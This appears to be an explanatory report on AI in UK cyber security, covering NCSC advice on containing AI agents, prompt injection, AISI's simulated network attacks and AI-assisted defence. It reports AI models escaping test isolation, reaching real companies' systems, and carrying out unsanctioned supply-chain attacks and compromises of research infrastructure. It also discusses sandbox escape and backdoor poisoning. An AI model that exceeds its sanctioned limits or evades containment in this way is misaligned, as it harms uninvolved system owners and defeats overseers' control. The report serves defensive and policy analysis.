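- **Credentials.** Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, for as short a time as possible. Separate software can add a password or key to a request so that the agent never sees it.
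- **Monitoring.** Organisations should record what the agent does and protect the records from alteration. They may want to begin with experiments in office hours, when more people are available to watch.
- **Stopping.** Somebody must always be able to halt the agent at once. This may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model, as well as closing the program.

A red line for the office worker's agent might be that it never sends an attachment outside the company. The developer could put this rule in the prompt, but a prompt injection might override it. If the company's mail server blocks such messages from the agent's account, the rule holds whatever the model has read. The server would also stop an agent that made the same mistake without an attacker, which is useful because the advice has to cover both cases.

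The NCSC presents its advice as provisional and expects good practice to change as the evidence develops. Sandboxes and limited permissions are well established in computer security, so there is good reason to expect them to help. But the NCSC warns that an agent might find a flaw in its sandbox and get out, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks. These precautions also limit agents that protect networks. Martin reports that defenders cannot yet use such agents as freely as attackers use AI.

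Human oversight is probably the weakest part. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants people either to approve actions beforehand or to watch and intervene. But Kate has warned about people clicking "approve" without understanding what they are approving, and the competition showed that an agent's reply can look normal when the agent has done something harmful, so a person who reads only the reply would approve it.

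### Questions that remain open

The hardest question is how to assure a system whose behaviour nobody can fully specify. Assurance of ordinary software usually starts with a statement of what the software should do. A tester can check that a payroll program deducts the right tax because the law defines the right amount. Nobody can define a sensible email summary as completely, or list everything an AI agent must avoid.

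The NCSC's Sociotechnical Security Group asks a version of this question in Problem 7, and so do Dongol and Raad in their question about verifying AI components. AISI has the closely related problem of testing frontier models. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, reports that AISI published technical guidance in October on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate these models. The government also wants independent firms to check AI systems, and the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, has a section on the challenges facing a market for such checks.

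A partial answer is to assure the limits around a model. Engineers can precisely define a rule that an agent must never send attachments outside the company, and they can test the mail server that enforces it without understanding the model. They can then say that one kind of harm is very unlikely, whatever the agent reads. They still can't say that the agent's summaries are accurate or complete, and for a doctor or a lawyer, a summary that omits a message could be a more serious failure than a leaked attachment.

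Researchers could make progress on other, narrower questions through experiments. Souly and colleagues ask whether backdoors survive the later stages of training, whether complex behaviours require more poisoned examples, and how developers can detect a backdoor in a finished model. A team could address the first question by poisoning a model early in training, giving it realistic safety training and then testing the trigger. Few people outside the AI companies could afford to do this with a model of frontier size.

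Nasr and colleagues ask how to test defences properly at a reasonable cost. Skilled people are still the best at finding attacks, but they are expensive and vary in ability, while automated methods are slow and often miss what people find. A cheaper method as good as a skilled attacker would let developers discover a weak defence before they publish it. Dziemian and colleagues leave for later work how an attack's success depends on how closely the harmful action resembles the agent's real task. An agent sorting email may be easier to persuade to mark a message as read than to transfer money.

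Kate asks how to get value from AI while limiting what it may act on, which she told Powell was among the most challenging problems in AI security. Researchers could study this by giving the same office tasks to agents with different permissions and recording how many tasks each agent completes and how many attacks succeed. A company could then see how much useful work it would lose if, for example, it forbade its agents to act on messages from strangers.

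## AI in the hands of attackers

An attack on an organisation's network usually has several stages: finding a target, getting in, moving through the network to something valuable, and stealing it or locking it up. AI can help at every stage, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### The stages of an intrusion

A criminal who wants the patient records of a chain of dental clinics would start by looking for machines that anyone on the internet can reach, such as the server behind the booking website, and working out what software they run. Scanning programs have long automated much of this, but a person usually had to read the results and decide what to try next. An AI agent can do that part too. In attacks during the autumn of 2026, automated tools tried to find and exploit weaknesses across organisations' internet-facing services "in quick succession", according to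 *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). An agent costs so little to run that it can be worth using against a dental chain that may never have justified a skilled hacker's afternoon.

The criminal can get in through a vulnerability that the clinics haven't patched, a stolen password, or a fake email that a receptionist believes. Most successful break-ins still rely on methods like these, according to the NCSC's 2026 Annual Review, which The IT Nerd's *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026) summarises. The NCSC says AI is making these methods more efficient and speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities and the development of exploits.

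The best models can find vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't know about. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, sets them challenges on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% on the easy challenges, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had rates of 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

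Once the criminal controls a receptionist's computer, they still have to reach the server that holds the records. To do so, they must learn how the network is laid out and gain wider permissions, often by taking over one account after another. The best evidence on this stage comes from AISI's simulated attacks, discussed below, in which models worked through a whole network without help. Real attacks provide some signs too. Faisal reports that some of the autumn's attacks gave the attackers a foothold, which agents or people could then use to go further.

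There is less evidence about the last stage. AISI's hardest simulation ended when the model controlled the target part of the network, so the model didn't have to copy files or get them out unnoticed. The NCSC's forecasts do cover ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

### Forecasts from 2024 to November 2026

The NCSC's formal assessments use a probability scale from the UK's intelligence analysts, in which each phrase stands for a range. "Likely" means about 55 to 75%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%.

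In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. In its 2025 assessment, which looked ahead to 2027, it judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make elements of intrusion more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. It also forecast that AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, and that the already short time between disclosure and exploitation would shrink further. It warned of a growing divide between organisations that could keep up and those that could not. Pat McFadden, the minister who launched the 2025 assessment, described it as declassified intelligence, according to Tech Monitor.

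The NCSC could be so confident partly because its main claim was modest. The claim would come true even if attackers improved at only some "elements" of an intrusion, and the assessment did not forecast that AI would carry out whole attacks alone.

The tone changed in June 2026, when the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies said in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk" and called for swift action. They added that "The timeline is not years, it is months", a line quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The leaders were appealing to people who run organisations, and they gave no probability for this timeline. Their claim is also hard to check, because a transformation of risk could mean many things.

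Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in a speech in mid-2026 that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Legacy technology is old equipment and software that an organisation still depends on, often after the maker has stopped issuing patches. Horne also said that the UK's critical infrastructure had faced 200 attacks linked to hostile states in the first five months of the year, as Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports. That figure doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI.

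In November the NCSC published a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028. The Annual Review came out the same month. Martin reports two of the NCSC's judgements:

- It is "highly likely" that someone will use AI-powered malware (malicious software) in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.
- China and Russia will "routinely" be using AI in their cyber operations by then.

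The first judgement is more dramatic than anything in the 2025 forecast, but a single attack would be enough to make it true. Its meaning also depends on what counts as AI-powered, since malware that queries a model while it spreads is a bigger development than ordinary malware whose author had help from a chatbot. The headline of *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC's press release for the review, said that the UK was "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". It left out the words "highly likely", which on the NCSC's scale leave a 10 to 20% chance that this won't happen.

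At the launch, Horne warned that the next few months could bring an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. He said the reason was that organisations had tolerated vulnerabilities for far too long and attackers could now find and exploit them on a once unimaginable scale, not that AI had produced new ways to attack.

### Whether attacks have increased

Martin reported that, as of late September 2026, nobody had seen a rise in attacks comparable to the surge in patches. Officials were still saying much the same when the Annual Review came out on 3 November. The review recorded 1,831 reported attacks between September 2025 and August 2026. The NCSC helped with 337 of these and classed 80 as nationally significant.

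Three weeks later the NCSC had changed its position. It announced in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post by three of its staff, that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September. Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* as saying that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents.

The attackers were using what the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks", software that connects an AI model to ordinary hacking tools and lets the model decide which to use. Its makers intended it for red teaming, in which an organisation pays people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Criminals can run it with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with commercial models they access through illegal resellers. Martin adds that the framework receiving the most attention was reportedly used to attack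 the European Commission. Faisal says some of the autumn's attacks caused downtime.

So the September observation no longer holds for attacks that use AI, though it may still hold for attacks as a whole. If a gang that used to scan the internet with conventional software switches to an agent, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises even if the gang attacks no more victims than before. Investigators may also have become better at recognising the new software. "Marked rise" isn't a number, so outsiders can't compare it with the increase in vulnerabilities that software makers have been finding. The Annual Review can't resolve this because its figures stop in August. The next one should be more informative, especially if the NCSC counts AI-assisted incidents separately.

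The attacks were not very original. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that a typical attacker could already get everything the agents' tools offered. The attackers gained speed, scale and persistence, at a lower cost. This fits Kate's remark to Powell that attackers were using AI mainly to go faster.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

Reports of real attacks show what criminals are doing with the models they can get, but tests give a better idea of what the best models could do. AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. In its earlier ranges, experts arranged vulnerabilities in a sequence, so each range had at least one route to the goal. AISI acknowledged that these ranges had no defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for setting off alerts.

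One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. No publicly released model had finished it before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the improvement was bigger on such multi-step attacks than on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the progress wasn't limited to one family of models.

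AISI also measures progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to nearly three hours at the slower rate and nearly six at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

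AISI therefore spent five months building a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the network has separate sections for office work, system management and research. It also has automated protection on individual machines. Most importantly, AISI did not plant a way in, and the network's designers did not know whether one existed.

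AISI told each model to take administrative control of the research section and gave it no further guidance. It tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had needed five months to build the test, and some news coverage compared that with the five-hour run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing one. AISI did not time human attackers on the range.

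Twelve successes in twelve attempts is a strong result, but it doesn't mean the model would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Luck is a less likely explanation for the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released only in July, though AISI notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

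AISI allowed a model 2.5 million tokens when estimating time horizons, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. A forecast based on the smaller token budget could easily underestimate what an attacker with $168 can do.

AISI was especially struck by how the two Astra models got through. They formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Earlier models had got through mainly by applying known techniques to flaws planted for them.

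### How far the result applies to real companies

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same help. According to Thesis9, OpenAI tightened the safeguards before releasing the model and vets anyone who wants fuller access. OpenAI rates the model "Critical", the top category on its own cyber security risk scale, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's results support this rating.

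The most serious flaw in the test was a mistake in the network's configuration, which let the models reach protected internal systems from the start without first breaking into the machines on the outside. They still had no passwords, but AISI says that in effect they began with a foothold already in the network. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can move through a well-defended network, but weaker evidence that it can get into one. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version of the range.

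Zero Energy was also easier to attack than a real company in some ways. Nobody was monitoring the network, so the models didn't need to avoid detection. A Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. It's unclear whether the network's small size and lack of cloud services or real users made it easier or harder to attack. The models had less to explore, but they also couldn't use some of attackers' favourite ways in, such as a careless employee.

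AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Zorz reports that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results. Human guidance may matter most in practice, because a criminal has no reason to leave the model to work alone. AISI did not measure how much a model could help a human attacker.

### The December warning

On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC responded with a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports its main judgements. The NCSC calls the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". It considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some of the UK's enterprise networks. The most vulnerable would be those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the NCSC's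 more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. The NCSC also warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, and expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

"Possible – perhaps likely" is less precise than the language of the formal assessments, and "a proportion" could be 2% of networks or 40%. But the claim is about the present, whereas in 2025 the NCSC forecast that parts of an intrusion would get faster over two years. By December 2026 it thought a model might already be able to carry out a whole intrusion. The NCSC now says that an organisation's analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. Its advice has changed much less. It wants organisations to put fewer systems on the internet, retire old ones and patch the rest within hours.

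For now, the companies that own the strongest models can restrict who uses them and for what. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months in earlier tests. The NCSC expects open models will likely reach a level comparable to that of the Astra models during 2027.

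This forecast assumes that the gap stays roughly the same. AISI said its comparison of open and closed models could not predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Astra models have since made another jump. If open models take longer to catch up this time, defenders will have longer to prepare. Criminals may also gain these capabilities sooner, by getting round the safeguards on a commercial model or buying access from a reseller.

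### When models reached real systems

AI models had already got into some real networks by accident. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Google said its Gemini model had breached three companies. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases involving its Claude models. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

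Martin reported in September that the models got in by basic means in most of the summer's cases. Some reused exposed credentials, which are passwords or keys left where others can find them. A moderately skilled person could have done the same. The cases therefore provide little evidence about well-defended networks, but they provide evidence that simulations don't, because the models got into working systems with real owners.

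These cases also show that an intrusion can happen without a criminal, since the people running the tests had not meant to attack anybody. AISI published a report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its own routine cyber evaluations, and on 1 October it described changes to the security of its tests. It had also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people will install, than earlier OpenAI models did. At first, it makes little difference to the owner of a breached system whether the intruder was a gang's agent or a laboratory's. It matters more afterwards, because a laboratory can admit the mistake and explain what its model did.

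### Speed, scale and kind

A change of speed or scale means attackers do what they did before, only faster, more cheaply or to more victims. A change in kind would let them do something they previously could not do however much they spent, or defeat a defence that used to work.

There is strong evidence that AI lets attackers work faster and at greater scale. The NCSC has seen this in real attacks, and the low cost of AISI's simulated attacks helps explain it. KBY Technologies argues that at a median of $168 per success, price is unlikely to stop a motivated attacker. A criminal who once had the resources to attack ten clinics carefully might now attack a thousand, including those previously spared only because nobody had got round to them.

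The case for a change in kind is weaker. The best evidence for it is that the Astra models did original research to get through Zero Energy. Skilled human researchers also form hypotheses, run experiments and build tools, so this is new for AI but not for attackers in general. But few attackers have those skills. If a criminal who lacks them can rent them for a few hundred dollars, a small company may face the sort of attack that once only a government or a very capable gang could mount.

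Cryptography is the other candidate, because patches and passwords can't replace widely used encryption if it is broken. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers reporting results that one of its Claude models had found in lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. Three papers support the security of some of these methods. The fourth describes a new way to attack certain lattice problems with a quantum computer. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the main US standards based on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to continue moving to the new methods. The NCSC has said that this work is separate from unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use,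 according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). Those discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch that week, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

The evidence for the first half of the "revolution" claim is stronger than when the NCSC announced the AI chapter in October. Attackers are using agents in real intrusions, and the best models can take over a simulated network that its designers had tried to secure. There is still no public case of an AI model breaking into a real organisation that had installed its patches, protected its passwords and assigned someone to monitor its network. Such a case would be much better evidence of a change in kind than another rise in attacks on old weaknesses.

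## AI in the hands of defenders

AI could help defenders find vulnerabilities, write and test patches, detect intrusions, and respond to them automatically. The evidence is strong for finding vulnerabilities and fairly good for writing patches. Developers can do both on a private copy of the software, where a mistake harms nobody. The evidence is much weaker for detection and response, which happen on networks that people are using.

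### Finding vulnerabilities

A common way to find flaws is fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer feeds a program vast numbers of unusual inputs and detects crashes. Suppose a photo viewer uses the caption length given in an image file without checking it. If the file gives the length as 10 characters but the caption has 10,000, the viewer may overwrite part of its own memory, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to take control of the computer. A fuzzer might create that file by chance. But if the viewer first checks that the file is a valid image, almost all the fuzzer's random files will fail the check and never reach the flawed code.

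A language model can read the code, work out what the check requires and produce files that pass it. It can also look for suspicious code directly and try to write an input that triggers the flaw. Even a failed attempt may give the fuzzer a good starting point.

The biggest public test of such systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the teams' code and the competition's records, and found that five teams had combined fuzzing with models that search for flaws directly. The winner, Team Atlanta, ran many independent methods side by side. Trail of Bits came second with a design that used mid-range models only where traditional tools fell short.

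The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The systems found 54 of them, or 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). (Early news reports give 77%, because DARPA at first counted 70 planted vulnerabilities.) The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted.

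The 86% combines the results of all seven systems, so it overstates what a company would get from running one of them. The search was also easier than that figure suggests. Zhang and colleagues report that 30 of the planted flaws were in recent changes to the code, each no longer than about 1,400 lines, which narrowed the search. Every scored project also came with a harness, a small program that lets a fuzzer feed inputs to the software. The organisers excluded five projects from the scoring for lack of a harness, and plenty of commercial software presumably has none either.

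Results from 2026 have surpassed those of the competition. In April, Mozilla announced that it had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser that Claude Mythos had helped to find, compared with 22 found by the previous version of Claude. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells protection for browsers, cited these figures in Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'*. The figures don't show how serious the flaws were, or whether both models had the same time and help. But specialists have searched Firefox for flaws for two decades, so even a few dozen new ones would have been notable. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra have since done much better than their predecessors in Irregular's tests on real software.

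### Writing and testing patches

A model might repair the photo viewer by adding a line of code that compares the caption's stated length with its real length and rejects the file if they differ. The system then rebuilds the viewer, opens the malicious file again to see whether it still crashes the viewer, and runs the existing tests to check that ordinary photos still open. If any step fails, the model reads the error message and tries again.

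In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws (68%), up from 25% in the semifinal. DARPA reports that they took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Some patches were a single line long, and one successful patch had more than 300 lines. The systems also patched 11 of the 18 real flaws. The news site CyberScoop reported that all 11 were in Java software and that the systems patched none of the six in C. Six flaws are too few to show that C is harder for the systems, especially since they did about equally well on planted flaws in both languages.

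DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this is the cost of any one success, whether a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, or a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched. One system working alone might patch each flaw for less, because all seven teams were paying to search the same software.

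The scoring was forgiving enough that a system whose submissions on a challenge were only 50% accurate lost just 6% of its points for that challenge. That was sensible in a competition meant to encourage new techniques, but no bank would accept patches with that error rate. A patch can also pass the tests and still be wrong. For example, a patch that made the photo viewer reject every file with a caption would stop the attack, and might pass if none of the test photos had captions. The organisers therefore planned to check the submitted patches by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on a system for writing patches.

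Much of the public evidence on patching in 2026 comes from companies that sell the models. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes an operation in which agents continuously look for flaws in the company's own software, confirm them and prepare tested fixes for review. Cloudflare, Ramp and Google are trying similar approaches. Even with some of the best models in the world, OpenAI needed more than 250 people during a recent push to fix serious flaws, and it treated the work as urgently as a live incident. OpenAI adds that a fix recorded as complete may not have been checked independently.

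### The patch wave

After somebody writes a patch, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it. In May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* of what would happen if patches began to arrive much faster. The post starts from technical debt, the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. A company might keep an old payroll server because replacing it would cost money this year, or a software maker might ship code it meant to tidy up later. In November the NCSC called this habit "tech on the cheap".

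Many of the resulting flaws sat in the code for years without causing trouble because nobody had found them. AI makes them much easier to find, and The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* explains that discoveries that would once have taken years could now come much faster. Whitehouse expects a "forced correction" across all types of software, in which makers have to rush to fix what they had put off.

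A software maker can use AI to find a flaw and write the patch in an afternoon, but that does little to speed up installation. Before a hospital patches a server, it has to check that the patch won't break the equipment connected to it, agree a time when the server can be offline, and have somebody on hand in case it fails to restart. Thousands of other organisations have to do the same.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the hospital's IT team can install 60 patches a month and normally receives 40. AI-assisted searches then raise the number it receives to 120 a month for six months, after which it falls to 30 because most of the old flaws are gone. The backlog grows by 60 a month and reaches 360. A patch that then joins the back of the queue waits six months, which gives attackers plenty of time to build an exploit. Once fewer patches arrive, the team reduces the backlog by only 30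 a month, so clearing it takes another year and the hospital is behind for a year and a half in total.

The NCSC recommends switching on automatic updates that don't interrupt the service, according to Computer Weekly. If half of the hospital's 120 monthly patches installed automatically, the team could keep up with the other 60 and no backlog would form. Where organisations can't install everything, the NCSC wants them to start with systems exposed to the internet and work inwards. If only one patch in ten affected such a system, the hospital could install those 12 almost at once each month, and the patches left waiting would be for machines that an attacker can't reach directly.

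Some flaws will never get a patch because the maker no longer supports the product. Organisations must then bring the system back into support or replace it. Either option is slow and expensive, and is often what they were trying to avoid when they took on the technical debt.

Whether this is a wave depends on how many old flaws there are and how many new ones programmers add. If developers use AI to write far more code without checking it any better, the number of patches may never fall back to 30 a month. Martin's September report of record patch rates fits Whitehouse's forecast, but it's too early to know when the rate will peak.

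### Detecting intrusions

An intruder leaves traces, such as a login at an odd hour or a program that contacts an unfamiliar server. Harmless activity produces similar traces all the time, so false alarms are a large part of the problem.

Suppose a network records a million events a day, of which 10 belong to an intrusion. A detector that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand still produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. Fewer than 1% of its alerts are real, and the analysts can't investigate them all properly.

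An AI agent could investigate every alert. For a login from Lisbon at 3 a.m., it might check whether the employee is travelling, whether the laptop is familiar and what the account did next. If the agent correctly dismissed 95% of the false alarms, the analysts would have about 60 alerts left to read. But it might also dismiss an alert about a real attack, and then probably nobody would look at that alert again. An attacker could try to cause this with a prompt injection.

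AISI and the NCSC count detection among the main defensive uses of AI, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month for security work. This shows that a large organisation finds the models worth running, but the figure covers all of NATO's security work with them and doesn't measure how many intrusions they caught or missed.

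Detection is also harder to test than vulnerability discovery. A tester can confirm a bug in a photo viewer by making the program crash. But if an agent reports that a network is clean, it may be right, or it may have missed a well-hidden intruder.

### Responding automatically

Once defenders detect an intruder, they might disconnect a machine, lock an account or restore files from a backup. An AI agent could do these things within seconds. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions in a simulated network and gets a score for the results. The score might go up for every minute a booking system keeps running and down for every machine the attacker takes over. Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, describes the use of reinforcement learning in its account of a UK programme called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence.

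Choosing the score is difficult. If the penalty for infected machines is too high, the agent may learn to switch off the whole network at the first sign of trouble, which keeps the network safe from the attacker but makes it unusable.

The NCSC's own plan in this area is Cyber Shield, a proposed national defence system in which "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents defend against attacks in real time. It would cover critical infrastructure, whose owners would control the agents. Part of the case for it is that the NCSC expects attackers to be able to run attacks autonomously from start to finish before long, which would leave people less time to react, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

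Cyber Shield needs six main functions. The Record reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities does not. The NCSC acknowledges that some of the functions will need significant research progress. According to the news site Futurescot, one of the advances needed is AI reliable enough for system owners to trust it to make safe changes in real time.

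Seemant Sehgal, who founded the security testing company BreachLock, told SecurityBrief UK that he supports the aim but doubts whether such agents will behave in live infrastructure as they do in controlled tests. Cyber Shield is still mostly a plan, so it can't yet show whether they will.

### Why defenders can't copy attackers

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that the difficulty goes deeper than immature technology. His post, the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, opens with a maxim from Halvar Flake, a security researcher, that attackers face technical problems while "all defensive problems are political problems". Martin gives the fullest account of the argument, which has four premises:

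1. An attacker's problems are mostly technical, such as whether an exploit works. A defender's are mostly about money, priorities and permission.
2. Automated tools work best when they get a clear signal of success. Attackers have one, because the exploit works or the malware "calls home". Defenders often don't.
3. A failed attack usually costs the attacker little. Defenders act on the live systems they are protecting, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the very disruption they wanted to prevent.
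4. Because mistakes are so costly and success is so hard to measure, a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

Chismon concludes that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", and that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defence struggles to keep up. He adds that a botched defence that takes down the company's IT would look to some board members much like an attack, except that they could complain to the people responsible.

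A failure rate that is acceptable to an attacker can be disastrous for a defender. An attacker's agent that tries 1,000 organisations and fails at 950 has still broken into 50, which the attacker would probably consider a success. If a defender's agent disconnects 1,000 machines over a year and is right 99% of the time, it has cut off ten healthy machines, one of which might run an operating theatre.

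Chismon suggests starting automated defence with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. Before automating anything else, he suggests considering its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Logging one employee out of a suspicious session is low-risk by all five measures, since at worst the employee has to log in again. Disconnecting a hospital's main database is high-risk by at least the first three.

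### The case for a defender's advantage

OpenAI is more optimistic. Its October 2026 policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, claims that "we are in a defender's window", a brief period when AI can give defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". According to OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, defenders have this advantage because they can let agents work directly on their own code, and because they can use frontier models while attackers have to rely on weaker open-weight ones.

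OpenAI stands to gain from this argument because it sells the tools that defenders would use. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced an expanded programme that lets security companies build OpenAI's models into their products. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The warning that the advantage won't last also helps the company, since it gives customers a reason to buy now.

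But the blueprint also admits that during internal tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, along with systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. In an earlier blog post, *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman wrote that the incident showed OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which introduced a specialised security model in November, accordingly stresses that the company trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set. A defender who gives an agent broad access to a network has good reason to care as much about whether it stays within limits as about how skilled it is.

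### How the two arguments hold up

The two arguments mostly apply to different work. OpenAI's is strongest for finding and fixing flaws in code, and Chismon's is strongest for making changes to systems in use.

Defenders looking for vulnerabilities get the same clear signal of success as attackers when a program crashes, so Chismon's claim that defenders lack such a signal doesn't hold there. The results from the AI Cyber Challenge and Firefox show how much AI can do with this signal. The signal is less reliable for patches, because a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Chismon's claim does seem to hold for detection and response.

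The patch wave is good evidence that many defensive problems are organisational. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026), an article from the consultancy Steelwise, repeats some of Chismon's examples, including getting a budget approved for new equipment and persuading somebody to allow time for patching. AI can't approve a budget, but it could make some decisions easier, for instance by testing a patch on a copy of the hospital's server so that the manager has some evidence to go on. OpenAI concedes that "A vulnerability report does not protect an organization" and that fixing the flaws that matter is the harder part.

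The claim that errors harm defenders more than attackers is also well supported. In the best-known example, which involved no attacker or AI agent, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. A clumsy attack may set off an alarm, but an attacker who is trying thousands of organisations loses little by alerting a few.

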